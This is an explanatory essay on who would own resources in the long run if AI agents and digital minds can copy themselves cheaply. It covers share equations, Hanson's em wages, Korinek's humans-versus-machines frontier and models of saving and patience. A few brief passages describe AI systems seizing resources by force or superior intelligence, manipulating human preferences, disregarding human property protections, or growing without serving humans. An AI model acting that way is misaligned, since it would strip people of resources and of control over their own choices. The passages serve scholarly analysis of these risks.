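# Long-run resource shares of AI agents and digital minds that copy themselves cheaply and pursue non-reproducing goals

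## What the question asks and how shares are computed

If a mind runs as software, making another one takes little more than another computer. Economists, evolutionary theorists and philosophers have asked who would own resources in the long run if minds could be copied this way, and whether any resources would still go to purposes that do not help their holder grow. The simplest version of the problem has two kinds of agent, both of which own resources, earn a return on them and can copy themselves. One kind puts everything it earns into further growth. The other spends part of its income on something that brings in no money and makes no copies, such as music, human comfort or paperclips. Other things being equal, the first kind's share of resources grows. The models disagree about how much, how fast and under what conditions.

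### Terms

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs as software and so can be copied exactly, whether it is an artificial intelligence or an emulation of a human brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, uses the term more narrowly for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle, and 50% that one will exist by 2050. When respondents were asked to assume a first digital mind by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously. Whether a system has experiences matters a great deal for judging the outcome, but it does not affect how resource shares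 are calculated.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over many steps, whether or not it has experiences. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) characterises such systems by their autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can plan for over long periods, and the range of actions open to them. An agent is relevant here if it controls resources or manages them for an owner whose goals it serves, even if it owns nothing itself. The *resource share* of a type is the fraction of all resources that agents of that type control.

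A *non-reproducing goal* is one whose pursuit uses resources without adding to the agent's future resources or copies. An activity can be partly non-reproducing, depending on how it affects later income. For example, a concert that draws a paying audience recovers some of its cost. Goals also differ in how many resources they require. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) imagines minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. An agent with only that preference could reinvest all its income, so its goal would not reduce its share of resources.

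The *copying cost* is the cost of making and running one more copy, mainly for hardware and energy, since duplicating the file costs almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for its production, so population growth that would take humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. Such growth is eventually limited by a *fixed factor*, an input that nobody can multiply, such as land, sunlight or the matter within reach. Its owner can collect *rent*, which is income beyond what it takes to keep the factor in use.

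*Surplus* is what an agent has left after using resources for the upkeep, copying and defence it needs to keep its position. The agent can put its surplus toward a non-reproducing goal without weakening itself.

### The share equation

Let s be the resource share of one type, g its growth rate, and ḡ the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. Then the share changes over time according to

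ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

A type that grows at 3% a year loses share when the average growth rate is 4% and gains share when it is 2%. A type's share is its holdings divided by the total, so the share grows at the type's growth rate minus the growth rate of the total. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the biological version, the replicator equation, in which a strategy's frequency grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Biologists would call g the type's *fitness*.

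For an agent that lives off its holdings, the growth rate is the return on those holdings times the fraction of the return that it reinvests:

g = r × k

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) applies the same kind of accounting to investors. In its leading example, each trader consumes a fixed fraction of wealth every period and invests the rest. When traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing, the market selects among the rules by the expected growth rate of wealth share. It favours a trader who combines the highest saving rate with bets that match the true odds.

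Suppose both types start with equal holdings and earn a return of 5% a year after upkeep. The first type reinvests everything, so its holdings grow at 5%. The second spends a fifth of its income and reinvests the rest, so its holdings grow at 4%. With continuous compounding, the ratio of the second type's holdings to the first's after t years is e^(−0.01t), which halves about every 69 years. After 500 years the ratio is e^(−5), or about 0.0067, and the second type holds about 0.7% of the total.

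Over the same 500 years, the spender's holdings have grown by a factor of e^20, about 485 million. It still spends a fifth of its income, so its yearly spending on its goal has grown by the same factor. It has lost nearly all of its share only because the grower's holdings have grown by a factor of 72 billion. The spender would have needed a return of 6.25%, a quarter higher than the grower's, to keep its share at one half.

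The pace depends heavily on whether the spending comes out of the gain alone or out of everything carried forward. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar contest between AI systems. Their unit is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power, enough for one copy of a reference model, so population size measures computing power and not the number of deployed models. A self-directed instance puts all the resources it generates in one cycle of training and deployment into further instances. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of them to serve humans. That fraction comes out of everything the instance would pass on to the next cycle, whereas the spender in the example above gives up part of the year's gain and leaves its capital alone.

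If c is a fifth, and we leave out the shared failures and human rewards that are the main subject of the model, the aligned type's size relative to its rival falls by a fifth every cycle and reaches the ratio of 0.0067 after about 22 cycles. Lo and Zhao put a cycle at three months to a year, so sorting that took five centuries in the first example would take between six and 22 years. In their full model, human help can offset some or all of this loss, which has the same effect as a higher return.

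### Share and amount

The same agent has a 0.7% share of resources and a 485-millionfold increase in the amount it holds in the same year. Whether the share persists is a separate question from whether the amount persists, because in a growing economy the amount can persist even when the share does not.

Suppose both types lose the same fraction of their holdings, for example to hardware failures or the defense of territory, and that fraction rises until total resources stop growing. This lowers both growth rates by the same number of percentage points, so the one-point gap remains and the share follows the same path as before. But because the total is now fixed, the spender's holdings shrink at the same rate as its share.

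| Years | Spender's share | Spender's holdings, growing total (start = 1) | Spender's holdings, fixed total (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 26.9% | 55 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 11.9% | 2,981 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.67% | 485 million | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 2.4 × 10^17 | 0.00009 |

The last column depends on how the limit operates. If the limit instead pushes the return towards zero, the gap between the types closes too, because the gap is a fifth of the return. This happens with securely owned land that lasts forever. An owner who spends only the rent never has to sell, so the grower has nothing to buy with its savings and the shares stop changing. A fixed total therefore hurts the spender much more when holdings wear out or rivals can take them than it does otherwise.

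For most of their results, Blume and Easley assume that total resources are bounded, and they define a trader as vanishing when its consumption tends to zero. Under that assumption, a trader's share tends to zero exactly when its consumption does. They note that their conclusions about who survives can fail if total resources grow fast enough.

A bounded total causes a second complication. The share equation always holds as an accounting identity, but the growth rates in it may depend on the size of the total. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) derives the shares of two interacting types from equations for their absolute numbers. We can tell which way the shares will move without knowing the total if the two types would grow equally fast in isolation or if the total grows without bound, but not if the total is bounded and the isolated growth rates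 differ. In one of the paper's cases, the second type drives the first to extinction when both have an isolated growth rate of 1. Raising the first type's rate to 1.5, with every interaction unchanged, lets both survive, and solving the paper's equations puts the first type at about 18% of the population. A type that does badly in direct competition can therefore survive if it grows well on its own.

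The size of the surplus also depends on the question. An agent that wants only to keep its present amount can spend its whole 5% return every year. An agent that wants to keep its share against a rival that reinvests everything has no surplus. Which aim makes sense depends on the agent's goal. Maintaining a museum takes a certain amount of resources, however much others own, while wanting most of the reachable universe to contain happy beings means wanting a share of it. A tiny share may also put the amount at risk, because an agent with 0.7% of all resources could have trouble defending them against one with 99.3%.

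### Labour, directing values and valued things

In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the directing values, and the children are what the parents value. In the present economy the three usually overlap, since most people work largely for their own benefit and that of their families, but they can be separate. Reading the two types as machines and humans conflates the three, so it does not follow that people lose everything once machines work better.

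Carlsmith expects that biological humans will be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work once AI is advanced enough. This claim concerns who produces the return r in the equation, not who decides how to use it. If AI agents earn 5% for human owners and faithfully carry out their wishes, those holdings count towards human goals even though no human does any work. AI labour could be aimed at human welfare even if humans contribute nothing, just as the children in the example are protected without contributing to their own protection.

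Carlsmith treats this separation as a simplification that may break down, and even where it holds, directing AI systems towards chosen goals can slow growth. Getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal may be difficult. Some goals also restrict how an agent can compete, for example by forbidding it to lie or requiring it to protect fragile bodies. Both problems would lower r for human-directed holdings, whereas the spender in the worked example has only a lower k. Even the lower k may be avoidable if an agent with any goal can copy the most competitive strategy now and spend later (the *strategy-stealing assumption*). However, a *power-maximiser*, which values growth for its own sake, would never need to switch from growing to spending.

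### Assumptions that decide the answer

Most of the disagreement between models comes from what they assume about copying, about returns and about selection.

The cost of copying determines how quickly income turns into new agents. The fidelity of copying is how exactly an agent's goals pass to its copies or successors. Suppose that, in the worked example, 0.1% of the grower's resources passes each year to copies whose goal has drifted to the spender's. The spender's share would then settle at 10% instead of falling towards zero, because at 10% the inflow balances the one-point disadvantage. Drift from the spender's goal to the grower's would make the spender's share fall faster.

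Law and custom settle who may copy and what a copy owns. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) reports a small simulation in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software serve the same customers under three sets of rules. In an ordinary market, the copy is a new supplier that owns its skill and receives the pay. Under a licensing rule, the original owner keeps the skill, and a temporary worker with no account of its own performs each task and then disappears. Under a succession rule, the copy is recognised as the original's successor. The simulation tested whether the rules are coherent enough to run, so it gives no long-run shares, but it shows that identical software can have different owners under different rules.

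*Returns to scale* describe how output responds when all inputs grow together. Under constant returns, output grows in proportion to inputs, so the gap between the two types' growth rates stays constant and the spender's share falls towards zero. If returns diminish for each type separately, as when each has its own niche, the grower's return may drop to 4% while the spender still earns 5%, so that both grow at 4% and their shares hold steady. Under increasing returns, a head start can decide which type wins, because a spender that begins large enough may earn the return it needs to keep up, a quarter higher than the grower's. These cases match the three outcomes that Hofbauer and Sigmund list for two competing types: one takes over, both coexist stably, or the starting shares determine the winner. Fixed factors eventually lower returns, or raise costs, for everyone who depends on them.

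Selection changes shares only if agents differ in how much they spend. If every agent spends a fifth of its income, all of them grow at 4% and no share changes, however harsh the competition looks. The difference in spending must also pass to copies and successors, since a habit that each new copy drops or acquires at random gives no type a lasting advantage. Even then, selection can be slow. A type that spends a hundredth of its income, rather than a fifth, still holds about 44% after 500 years and takes 10,000 years to fall to 0.7%.

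## Wages and rents when workers can be copied

The share equation takes the return on an agent's holdings as given. For agents that live by selling their work, that return depends on how many others offer the same work, and copying can raise that number quickly. Economists usually start from Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument about human populations.

### The Malthusian mechanism

The argument assumes that a population grows whenever its workers earn more than *subsistence*, the income that lets them just replace themselves. It also assumes that some input, such as farmland, is fixed, so each additional worker adds less to output than the one before. Wages therefore fall as the population grows, and growth stops when they reach subsistence. A better plough raises wages for a time, but the population then grows until wages are back to subsistence, leaving more workers at the same wage as before.

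Human populations approach subsistence wages slowly. If wages would reach subsistence after the workforce had doubled six times, a population growing 2% a year would take about two centuries to get there, and in the meantime inventions may raise wages faster than births lower them. If the workers are software, and factories double the stock of hardware every year, it takes six years. A copy also starts with all the skills of the original, whereas a child needs many years of upbringing.

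Copying also changes the wage floor. In a purely human workforce, wages below subsistence cause starvation, which shrinks the labour supply and pushes wages back up. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that this protection disappears once AI systems can do all the work humans do. Wages can then settle at the running cost of an AI worker, which may be too little to feed a person.

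### Hanson's models of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to simulated human brains, which he called uploads and later *ems*. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) assumes that engineers will learn to simulate the small parts of a brain before anyone knows how to program human-level intelligence from scratch. In that case, human-like labour would still be valuable, and uploads could supply it.

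His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more beings like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it starts with, would give it a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its earnings. A shortage of savings therefore does little to slow copying. Lawyers who reason this way keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level any of them will accept. A few such lawyers are enough to lower pay across the whole profession, and much of the profession would then be copies of one person.

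Hanson thought copying might stop when wages fell so low that almost no capable upload considered another copy worth making, or only when a copy could no longer pay for its own upkeep. He expected wages to fall past the first point, because uploads willing to work for very little would make up a growing share of the population. Over many rounds of copying, the lineages with the highest long-term financial return would come to dominate. Uploads who disliked copying would become relatively rarer, and so eventually would those who copied for its own sake, whatever the return. The lineages that remained would keep only as much leisure as made them more productive overall.

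Even so, Hanson thought that most ordinary people could gain. Total wealth would rise while wages fell, so someone who owned a little of everything, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. This works only if a large part of upload wages goes to repaying loans and people diversify their investments before their own wages collapse. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to expect "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", whose wealth would grow but become a smaller fraction of the total, like the spender's in the earlier example.

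Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put machine workers into a standard growth model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is human and machine labour added together, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. While machine workers are too expensive to build, computers make human labour more productive and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors add them until a machine's wage only just covers the cost of its hardware, meaning interest on the purchase price plus the loss as newer hardware gets cheaper. If the interest rate is constant, wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

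With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years, output grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% a year with them. With machine workers, wages halve every two years. Together, these figures imply that the machine workforce grows by about 80% a year. The incomes of humans who keep a fixed fraction of the capital grow as fast as output. In one variation, people want certain services only from other people, and such work keeps 5% of output. Human wages then rise with world output, and the economy's doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27.

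These results are the same whether or not the machines are property. Hanson made this point in an online exchange in October 1998, explaining that he had not assumed slavery. A machine that owns itself must still repay whoever financed it, and competition holds its wage to the same level.

Hanson's model leaves 23% of income unassigned. He chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital, which add up to 0.77. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, these payments account for 77% of total income. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep growth steady and did not say who receives the rest. If the diminishing returns come from a fixed factor such as land, its owner would receive the remainder.

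Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out the scenario, assuming cheap brain emulations ("ems") and competitive markets with little regulation. By the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Hanson estimates that the economy doubles every few weeks, based on how fast present-day factories could reproduce their own mass and on the historical acceleration of growth. Most wages go to 1,000 *clans*, each consisting of all the copies of one person. Owning ems brings little profit, because their work pays little more than it costs to run them. Biological humans live comfortably at the margins of this society.

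The book also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. Instead, AI systems have become capable workers while human brain emulation remains undeveloped. The book's predictions about em personalities and family life depend on ems being human minds, but its wage argument applies to any worker that is cheap to copy.

### A worked example of the surplus

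Suppose that output depends on labour and one unit of land, according to

Y = L^0.7 × 1^0.3

and that running a copy costs 0.1, including hardware and energy. Copies enter as long as one more adds at least its cost. The last copy adds 0.7 × L^(−0.3), and setting this equal to 0.1 gives L = 7^(1/0.3), or about 656 copies. They produce about 94. Each earns 0.1, so the wage bill is about 66, and all of it pays for hardware and energy. The remaining 28 goes to the landowner as rent.

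Each copy in this economy needs its whole wage to pay for running, so it has nothing left to spend on music. The landowner can spend its rent of 28 per period on music, human comfort or paperclips without reducing production. The rent exists because every copy earns only what the last one adds to output, 0.1, while the average copy produces 0.14.

| Running cost | Exponent on labour | Copies | Output | Wage bill | Rent |
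|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 65 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 656 | 93.7 | 65.6 | 28.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 6,613 | 472 | 331 | 142 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 3,277 | 819 |

Halving the running cost multiplies the number of copies by ten, and output and rent by five. The landowner's share stays at 30%, because it depends only on the exponents. If the exponent on labour rises to 0.8, the landowner's share falls to 20%, but the rent rises from 28 to 819 because the same land now supports far more workers. Cheap copying can therefore leave the workers with nothing to spare while greatly increasing the rent available for other purposes.

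The surplus also depends on what the landowner wants. A landowner who values copies for their own sake can use the rent to run more of them, even though each extra copy adds less to output than it costs. This can continue until there are about 2,154 copies. Output has then more than doubled to 215, but running the copies also costs 215, so no surplus remains.

If production needs no land and each copy produces 1 however many there are, there is no rent, and each copy continues to bring in 0.9 more than it costs. Whoever receives that margin can spend it or build more hardware, and the population grows as fast as the reinvested part allows, so the share equation applies again. A fixed factor such as land removes the workers' surplus and gives its owner an income that does not depend on continued growth.

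### Owners of land, hardware and designs

Land in this example stands for any fixed factor. Its owner collects the rent as long as the law or the owner's strength protects the property.

Hardware owners can collect something similar, but only while hardware is scarce. Suppose the existing machines can run 100 copies. The last copy then adds 0.176, so employers bid the price of running a copy up to that amount. Hardware owners earn 0.076 per copy above cost, or 7.6 in total, about as much as the landowner receives. This profit attracts new factories. As they bring capacity closer to 656 copies, the profit shrinks to zero. If the factories run short of some material, the profit passes to whoever owns the material.

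The third candidate is the owner of the design, the trained model or scanned brain from which the copies are made. In his blog post *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson repeated his forecast that ems would work for near-subsistence incomes. A reader objected that the scarce input might be the em's blueprint rather than land, and argued that the rent would go to the original person's copies if they held property rights over that blueprint.

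Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, explain when a technology earns its owner a rent. Any number of people can use a design at once, so its owner can charge for it only by keeping others out, for example through secrecy or patents. Innovators will earn more than their costs if few people are able to innovate, but if many are equally able, they compete until the expected profit from developing another design is zero.

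In the worked example, suppose one owner controls the best design and charges a licence fee for each copy. With no rival, the most profitable fee raises the cost of a worker from 0.1 to 0.143. A rival design limits the fee. If the rival is 10% less productive, the same amount of work costs 0.111 with it, so employers will pay no more than 0.111 for a worker of the better design, including the fee.

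| Best rival design | Cost of a worker | Copies | Licence income | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 200 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 10% less productive | 0.111 | 462 | 5.1 | 22.0 |
| 1% less productive | 0.101 | 635 | 0.6 | 27.5 |
| Equally productive | 0.100 | 656 | 0 | 28.1 |

As the designs become more alike, licence income disappears and land rent rises. Hanson relies on this effect when he expects competition among 1,000 scans to bring wages close to the cost of hardware. The remaining gap, a factor of four in his estimate, could include some payment for skill or training.

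Several things can slow this process. In his 1994 article, Hanson expected that copy families might sell labour well above the cost of running a copy to recover their training costs, and might centralise copying decisions to keep prices high. That works only if the families that can do the job are few enough to coordinate. Price competition between near-identical designs eliminates the rent, but Korinek and Stiglitz describe why firms might not develop such designs. A firm considering an expensive new design may expect the incumbent to cut its price to running cost as soon as the rival appears. The firm could then never recover its investment, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps its monopoly.

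### Korinek's humans and machines

In all these cases somebody owns the land, and the models so far have mostly cast that owner as human. The economist Anton Korinek dropped this assumption. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gave both the same description. Each type absorbs resources to maintain, improve and multiply itself, supplies labour, and changes in number according to a law of motion:

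next period's population = G(x) × this period's population

Here x is the amount of resources absorbed per unit of population, and G is a growth factor. A type's subsistence level is the x at which G equals 1 and its population holds steady.

In the simplest version, humans and machines do the same work and share a fixed factor. We can apply the worked example's numbers to this version by assuming that a human needs 0.3 to live and a machine still needs 0.1. Without machines, humans who own all the land multiply until their average income is 0.3, at about 55 people. One more worker would then add 0.21 to output. A machine would use 0.1 of that, so the humans would gain 0.11 by building it.

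Humans keep gaining until the last machine adds only 0.1 to output. The economy then contains about 515 machines and 141 humans. Each human earns a wage of 0.1, too little to live on, and receives another 0.2 as a share of the rent. Korinek calls this point the human maximum. Beyond it, every further machine uses more than it adds, and the land supports fewer people. If machines own all the land, the economy consists of 2,154 machines and no humans.

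Korinek calls the line of possible populations between these extremes the *Malthusian frontier*. The economy's position on it depends on who owns the land. Machines and humans support each other's growth until the human population reaches its maximum, then compete along the frontier. If a machine needed more than 0.21, even the first machine would reduce the number of humans.

Korinek notes that the human maximum has two legal interpretations. Either humans own the machines, or the machines are free but own nothing except their labour. The allocation of resources is the same in both cases, which agrees with Hanson's remark about slavery.

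No surplus is left on this frontier, because under the law of motion both types spend all their income on maintaining or enlarging their own populations. Owners who limit their numbers can keep a surplus. If 50 humans own all the land and choose not to multiply, each has an income of about 0.66, more than twice what a human needs, and can spend the excess on anything.

Korinek also found that if machine productivity keeps rising, the marginal product of human labour and the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if machines never acquire property rights, so that the economy stays at the human maximum; if the fixed factors needed for human consumption have no value to machines; or if machines need some good that only human labour can help produce.

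In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists ways ownership could shift towards machines. Within the market, machines might start with property of their own or accumulate it faster than humans do. Outside the market, they might obtain resources through superior intelligence or force. Either way, an economy in which machines produce only for other machines could function. Any entity that absorbs resources creates demand, so Korinek rejects the common claim that an economy needs human customers.

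In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, a talk at the University of Virginia, Korinek (2019) compared human prospects with the history of horses, which lived in symbiosis with people until tractors made them useless on farms. He also relabelled the American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, calling household consumption (68% of GDP) "human absorption" and investment (18%) "machine absorption". The relabelling shows how much of current output goes into equipment and buildings, but it is weak evidence that machines are gaining economic independence, because people and firms decide on that investment and expect to receive the return.

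### Rising rents and possible remedies

Korinek and Stiglitz use a similar model to separate short-run effects on wages from later ones. While other capital is fixed, an additional unit of machine labour lowers the wages of existing workers and raises the income of capital owners by the same amount. Output also rises by the new machine's wage. If capital can then grow in step with labour, wages recover to their earlier level, even though the human share of income tends to zero. If production also needs land or another fixed resource, real wages fall and the resource's owners receive the gains. Workers can lose even when production needs no land, because rich owners may outbid them for housing.

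The two economists expect the Malthusian outcome to arrive gradually. While machines are few, they mostly use materials that matter little to people, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole gains from trading with them. As machines multiply, they compete for land and energy and push up the prices of both. People whose income does not keep pace have to cut back. The human population can shrink without anyone starving, since many couples may decide that they cannot afford the space and education they want for two children.

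One remedy is to tax land rent. In the worked example, a government could take the landowner's entire rent of 28 without changing the number of copies, since the land would remain in use and the last copy would still earn its cost. Hanson's 1994 proposal to tax uploads and their copies would lose some of this surplus. A tax of 0.02 per copy raises the cost of a worker to 0.12 and reduces the number of copies to 357, so tax revenue and land rent total about 25.5 instead of 28. Hanson added that, if we count every copy as a person, a tax on copies would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

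Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest a human "reservation", in which people keep some of the scarce resources they start out owning. Rising prices do people no harm as long as they keep and use these resources. But machines may be more patient and may earn more from the same land, so they could offer prices that tempt people to sell. The law would have to forbid such sales and, for resources that get used up, such as energy, grant permanent rights to a regular supply. A government could instead pay everyone an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources. All of these measures work only if the machines respect them.

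### Recent models of reproducible labour

Economists now usually treat computing power as the input that produces labour. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and humans may keep some of the rest. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, while labour's share of total income converges to zero.

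In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes linear in computing power and labour, so an extra unit of either adds the same amount however much already exists. This resembles the worked example's version without land. People can lose almost all of their share while their wages stay the same.

Epoch AI's essay includes land and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. New technology may raise wages for many years, since more AI workers also mean more researchers. But productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technical progress must therefore eventually slow, after which the scarcity of land and energy pushes wages down. The essay gives a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, but these probabilities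 are a personal guess, not a result of the model. The prediction of an eventual fall assumes that physical limits bound innovation and that some essential inputs are scarce and cannot grow through investment.

Some economists reply that humans will always have a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they will give up less by doing some kinds of work than AI systems would. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that it implies only gains from trade, and that the resulting wage may still be too low to buy food. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, adds that the argument depends on workers being unable to do two jobs at once. An AI system can start a second copy, so it gives up only the cost of running that copy. If that cost is tiny, the most an employer would pay a human for the same work is also tiny.

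### AI systems as consumers

Jan Kulveit's main objection is that economists use assumptions that suit a human economy when they model one with advanced AI, often without stating them. One of his two main examples is the assumption that only humans consume. In standard models, firms seek profit, but it goes to human owners and workers, who spend it on what they want. Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending should count as consumption too. He therefore wants economists to state whether the AIs in their models are agents, whether they own capital, and what system of government maintains the assumed property rights. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys open questions about an economy in which AI systems carry out long plans with little human oversight.

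A commenter asked which conclusions would fail, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seemed unaffected by whether some consumers are AIs. In reply, Kulveit named two works, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, whose central assumptions he considers implicit and very unlikely to hold. He named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake.

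The commenter has a good case about total output. If an AI system owns the land in the worked example and spends the rent on paperclips, there are still 656 copies, with output of 94 and rent of 28. National accounts would look much the same as if a person had spent the money on concerts. But high output does not imply human prosperity, because no human receives any of the 28 in rent. Output changes only if the AI owner spends the rent on more copies, which moves the economy towards 2,154 copies and no surplus.

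Even if humans own the land and decide how to spend the rent, AI systems could shape what they want. Economic models usually take people's preferences as given, but Kulveit doubts that this will remain reasonable when people deal with far more capable minds. He compares people in that position to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants by persuasion, by manipulation or simply by explaining the consequences.

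## Saving, patience and risk as determinants of who owns the capital

Rent and profit go to whoever owns the land and machines, and owners differ in how much of that income they spend. Growth theory explains this difference by how patient the owners are, so it can show which owners keep their capital and how much they can still afford to spend.

### Why the most patient owner ends up with everything

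An owner's *discount rate* measures its impatience, so an owner with a rate of 2% a year values a benefit next year about 2% less than the same benefit now. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, conjectured that a society whose members discount at different rates would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this conjecture for an economy in which nobody can borrow. In the only equilibrium that stays constant over time, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

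Suppose two owners have discount rates of 2% and 4% and earn the same return r after replacing worn-out equipment.

An owner who postpones spending for a year earns a return of r on it. If r is higher than the owner's discount rate ρ, postponing is worthwhile, so the owner plans to spend less now and more later. If r is lower than ρ, the owner does the opposite. Under *logarithmic utility*, where every doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction, planned spending grows at exactly r − ρ.

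Next, suppose that each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. At a return of 5%, both owners accumulate capital, which lowers the return. Once the return drops below 4%, the impatient owner starts to reduce its holdings, while the patient one keeps adding to its own.

The return can settle only at 2%. Above 2%, the patient owner adds capital, which pushes the return down. Below 2%, even the patient owner sells off capital, which pushes the return up. At 2%, the impatient owner still spends more than it earns, so it eventually runs out of capital.

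Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved a stronger result for a continuous-time model. From any starting distribution, every household except the most patient has no capital after some finite date. In models that divide time into periods, however, impatient households must run out of capital repeatedly but may own some in between. In one published example, even the most patient household keeps running out.

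Becker's ban on borrowing protects the impatient by stopping them from spending their future wages in advance. Mitra and Sorger cite Truman Bewley's 1982 proof that without the ban, consumption falls to zero for everyone but the most patient.

The result also requires discount rates to stay constant. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), where patience varies and owners take account of each other's saving, more than one owner keeps capital in the long run. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) cites two older variants, by Lucas and Stokey and by Sarte, in which ownership also stays divided.

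### What the survivor can spend

The most patient owner does not have to give up its goal in order to win. Suppose an owner with logarithmic utility lives entirely off its wealth W and starts by spending c a year. Its spending grows at r − ρ, and we discount future spending at r to find its value today. The return cancels out:

value today = ∫ c × e^((r − ρ)t) × e^(−rt) dt = c / ρ

An owner that wastes nothing sets this equal to its wealth, so c = ρ × W. With a 2% discount rate, it spends 2% of its wealth every year, whatever return it earns. The spender in the first section, who used up a fifth of a 5% return, behaved like an owner with a 1% discount rate.

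In the long run the return on capital equals the survivor's discount rate, so the survivor spends the whole return and its capital stays constant. It can spend all of this income on music or paperclips without losing its position, unless a more patient rival appears.

The example from the previous section shows how much there is to spend. Let capital K, which now includes the machines that run digital minds, take the place of labour:

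Y = K^0.7 × 1^0.3

Suppose that 5% of the capital wears out each year and that a separate owner holds the single unit of land, spends the rent and never sells. Capital then grows until its annual return, minus the 5% needed for replacement, equals the lowest discount rate among its owners.

| Lowest discount rate | Capital | Output | Spending by capital owners | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 932 | 120 | 37 | 36 |
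| 2% | 2,154 | 215 | 43 | 65 |
| 1% | 3,602 | 309 | 36 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 6,191 | 451 | 6 | 135 |
| 0 (spends nothing) | 6,613 | 472 | 0 | 142 |

Suppose the 2% owner has won, and then a power-maximiser that spends nothing arrives. Its holdings grow as long as the return is above zero, so it keeps building machines after the 2% owner has stopped. This pushes the return below 2%, so the 2% owner spends more than it earns and loses its capital. The process ends when machines earn only enough to cover their own replacement. Capital owners then have no surplus, but the landowner's rent has risen from 65 to 142.

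If the power-maximiser also gets the land and spends the rent on more machines, as the copy-loving landowner did in the previous section, capital can grow to about 21,700. Replacing worn-out machines then takes the entire output of 1,086.

The landowner therefore holds the only surplus left, and the power-maximiser will offer a high price for the land. Land that earns 1 a year in rent costs 50 when the return is 2% and 1,000 when it is 0.1%. A landowner with logarithmic utility and a 2% discount rate spends 2% of the land's market value each year. When the rent is tiny compared with the price, it has to sell almost 2% of its land a year to fund that spending, and after a century it has only about 14% left. Impatient owners of a fixed factor can thus keep it from passing to a perfectly patient rival only if they live on the rent without selling land.

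### When capital replaces labour

Becker's impatient households lose their capital but still have their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens when wages stop mattering. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

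Until now, capital and labour have complemented each other. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also note that most inventions save labour, which suggests labour is the scarce input.

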